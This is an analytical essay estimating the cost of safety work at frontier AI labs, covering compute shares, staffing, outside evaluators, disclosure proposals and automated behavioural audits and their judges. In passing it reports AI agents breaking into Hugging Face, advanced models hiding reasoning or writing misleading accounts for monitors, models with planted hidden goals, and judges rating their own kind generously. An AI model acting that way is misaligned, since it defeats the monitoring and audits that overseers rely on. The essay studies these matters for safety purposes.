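Anthropic came closer to publishing a safety budget in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, partly because compute is easier to verify than most other research inputs. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

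Converting that into dollars takes some guesswork. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went into research, 6% of that half would be about $300 million a quarter.

The 6% includes both upkeep and research on new methods, and it presumably leaves out the filters on customers' requests, which aren't research. It also covers only one week, which ended four days before the release of Opus 5. Testing may have been unusually heavy that week, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

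After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to monitor its riskiest work more closely. In August it reported that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI says it won't pass on to customers (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Most of this is an operating cost, but the monitor will also need re-validation whenever the models it covers change.

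### What became of OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing resources. That month, the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen sources, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised amount and had repeatedly refused the team's requests.

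Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing would have become small, because the promise was for a fixed amount. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute and gave the team 20 of them, five a year for four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, the team's share would have fallen from 10% in the first year to 0.4% in the fourth.

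OpenAI disbanded another group, its mission alignment team, in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The team's job was to make sure everyone benefits from very advanced AI, so its closure is weak evidence of how many people maintain safeguards.

### Staff, public institutes and outside evaluators

Staff figures are older and less complete. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, estimated that the number of people there working on the long-term risks of AI had dropped from about 30 to 16. Both sets of figures cover researchers, so they probably leave out many of the engineers and policy experts who adapt safeguards for each release.

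A published salary gives some idea of what their time costs. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Over 230 working days, the salary comes to about $2,400 a day. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 took "many person-days". If that meant 300, the labour would have cost about $720,000 at OpenAI's rate, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute every ten minutes. Staff pay is a small expense for a company of this size, though a shortage of people who can do the work could still delay a release.

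Government institutes are much smaller. Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became AISI in 2023, and by 2025 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year. These sums pay for research, staff and grants as well as tests, so dividing them by the number of models tested wouldn't give the cost of testing each one.

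METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its donors therefore cover part of the cost of assessing each new model. The European Commission does pay outside evaluators. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it evaluate risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but those contracts include building tests as well as running them. Outsiders can only estimate the cost of a single job, by multiplying the hours worked by an assumed hourly rate. At $200 an hour, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards would cost about $15,000.

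### Figures that would isolate upkeep

None of these disclosures separates upkeep from new safety work. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would produce much better data, although its purpose is to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their processors, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that independent auditors should check the reported split and whether the company is hiding any computing.

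Larsen and Dean's categories would still scatter upkeep across the report. They count work as "capabilities" if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. The likely sorting would be:

| Work for a new model | Category |
|---|---|
| Refusal training, as part of general post-training | Capabilities research |
| Refitting a probe or retraining a classifier | Non-capabilities research |
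| Running the tests before release | Internal use of models |
| Running the filter on customers' requests (operation) | Safeguard classifiers |

Measuring spending by computing use would leave out labour. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest that activities which use little computing hardly matter when deciding what counts as a capabilities activity. That makes sense if the aim is to limit AI progress, but an expert who reads transcripts for a week uses almost no computing and may be the most expensive part of a test.

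To separate upkeep from other spending, a developer would have to publish the records needed for the upkeep formula for each technique. In an invented example, the entry for a cyber filter might be 500 hours of retuning, 300 hours of retesting, 2,000 processor-hours and $40,000 for outside attackers. Three or four such entries from successive releases would show whether the filter was getting more expensive to maintain. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access to internal data, and they could eventually collect these numbers.

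### How an automated audit runs

AI could reduce the cost of maintaining safety techniques by doing much of the work itself. Automated behavioural audits are the most developed example. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for running them, and tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios.

A researcher starts an audit by writing a scenario in a sentence or two, such as "The model keeps a charity's accounts and finds that the director has been paying himself. See whether it will help him hide this." A second model, the auditor, then writes the system prompt, invents the charity and decides which tools the tested model can use, such as a ledger and an email account.

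The auditor then plays everyone else. As the director, it asks for the monthly report. When the tested model opens the ledger, the auditor makes up the suspicious payments in it. If the model refuses to hide them, the auditor can go back a few steps and try again, perhaps with a director who claims that the board approved the money. The auditor continues until it has an answer or runs out of turns.

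Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it on measures such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. It also cites the passages behind its scores, so people can go straight to the worst cases.

Automated tests still need people to read the scenarios. In its trial of Petri, Anthropic gave models evidence of plainly harmless acts presented as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. Some models tried to report them anyway. An automated judge that only counted reports to the authorities would have treated these like reports of a real crime, and only someone who read the scenarios would see the difference.

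Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, automates the writing of scenarios too. The researcher describes one behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when comparing several models. The software then works out what the behaviour would look like, invents situations that might bring it out, runs them with the tested model and scores the results. Anthropic built tests of four behaviours for 16 models this way and said the work took a few days. Because Bloom can write new situations each time it runs, a test stays usable even if its old questions leak into a model's training data, but changing the situations adds some noise to comparisons between models.

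In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that doesn't need a simulated user. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the last answer and has a new model write a replacement. The conversations look natural because they're real, and OpenAI has one fewer model to validate. But the method can't test situations that no user has yet created, so it is less useful for a model with new abilities.

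### What the audits save

Anthropic's current audit includes about 4,100 sessions with each model. If a person takes half an hour to read a transcript, at a cost of $50, reading all of them would cost $205,000. If the auditor, the tested model and the judge together use $5 of computing per session, an automated audit would cost $20,500. Having people read the worst 5% of transcripts would add about $10,000, for a total of roughly $31,000, or 15% of the cost of having people read everything.

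Without automation, developers would have paid people to read a few hundred conversations for each model, not 4,100. Much of the saving from automation has therefore gone into more thorough testing, and a developer's spending on audits may not have fallen at all.

The tools do make testing easier to share. AISI used an early version of Petri, so neither side had to build its own auditor from scratch.

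### Who checks the auditor?

The quality of an automated audit depends on the model that judges the results. For Bloom, Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, came next with 0.75.

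With only 40 transcripts, the 95% range is roughly 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't certain which is the better judge. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that rated every transcript two points too harshly could still get a perfect 1. That judge would be fine for comparing models, but a developer that used its scores to block any release above 5 would block some by mistake.

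Researchers can also test an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic made ten models with deliberate quirks, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from a normal model. For the tenth, a closer look suggested that the normal model behaved the same way about as often.

Flaws are much harder to find if nobody has described them first. In July 2025, Anthropic gave an AI agent a model with a hidden goal and asked it to work out what was wrong. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In an earlier contest with the same kind of model, three of four human teams found the goal, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The 2025 evidence therefore suggests that automated audits measured known problems well but were unreliable at discovering new ones. Both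 the agents and the models they have to investigate are far stronger today.

The auditor in these tools is also a model, so it will need replacing too. An old auditor may be too weak to create a convincing test scenario or notice a subtle deception, just as Anthropic's older models failed to spot loopholes in its training exercises. Each new auditor also has to be checked. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models can often recognise their own writing and tend to rate it more highly than people do. If the same is true of conduct, a Claude judge may grade a Claude model too generously.

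Defenders of automation can answer that one validated auditor serves many tests. If validation takes three person-months and the auditor then saves half a person-month on each test, it makes up the validation time after six tests and saves a net five person-months after 16. The auditor also doesn't have to change with every release. Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 as its simulated user for three models in a row, so any validation could serve all three. Anthropic can also reuse the human scores by giving the same 40 transcripts to any future judge.

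I find the economics of that answer convincing on these numbers, but sharing an auditor also means sharing its mistakes.

A blind spot that used to affect one test would now affect 16, and their results would all agree. Running a second auditor from another developer on a sample of the scenarios would catch some of these errors, but that auditor would need to be validated too.

### Faster upkeep, more models to maintain

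Automation extends well beyond audits. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it meets when AI makes its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained without much help from AI. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on an investigation by METR, where she works.

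These figures are for research in general, and safety upkeep may not speed up as much. Software can generate training examples, refit probes and run tests, but people still have to decide what a model should refuse and whether to believe a surprising result. If AI completely took over 80% of the work for the invented developer whose upkeep came to 18 person-months per release, 3.6 person-months would remain. A better AI couldn't reduce that further unless the developer also let it make some of those decisions.

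Automation can also speed up model releases. If the developer released five times as many models a year, its staff would spend as much time on upkeep as they did before automation, because five times 3.6 is 18. Automation therefore reduces the time spent on upkeep each year only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up releases.

### A bigger bill and a smaller share

Development spending has risen so fast that almost any safety budget would be small by comparison. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Josh You estimates the growth at roughly fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

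If upkeep had cost Anthropic 5% of the 2023 figure, or about $22 million, and then doubled every year, it would cost about $173 million by 2026. That is eight times as much, but its share would have fallen to 0.4%. A 5% share in 2026 would be $2 billion.

A falling share could mean that safeguards take fewer resources to maintain relative to the models, or that the developer is neglecting them. To tell which, readers also need results such as how long the safeguards hold up against attackers. The share is measured against total compute, which includes serving customers, so it could also fall when sales boom, even if the company hasn't changed how it develops models.

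A small share does suggest that a developer could spend more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking the extra computing from customers with taking it from research on making AI more capable. Taking it from that research delays new abilities, which gives safety research more time but also postpones the benefits to customers. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI development continues at full speed, and spending customers' computing on safety early cuts it to 51%. These probabilities are assumptions and outputs of the model and are not based on measured safety spending. They also depend on safety research turning computing into protection at a predictable rate.

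### Models that money may not make safe

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

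Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so we can't tell from the report how common the view is. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said publicly that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune (2026)).

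If they are right, the formula for upkeep can't be applied to these models, because it requires the cost of building each technique and nobody can price a technique that doesn't exist. Automated audits may become less useful at the same point. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. A judge that reads transcripts could then give a dangerous model good scores, and running another 4,000 sessions wouldn't correct the scores.

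Spending still buys partial protection, through measures that developers can at least budget for. OpenAI's extra monitoring uses computing power, its two-week pause took time, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.
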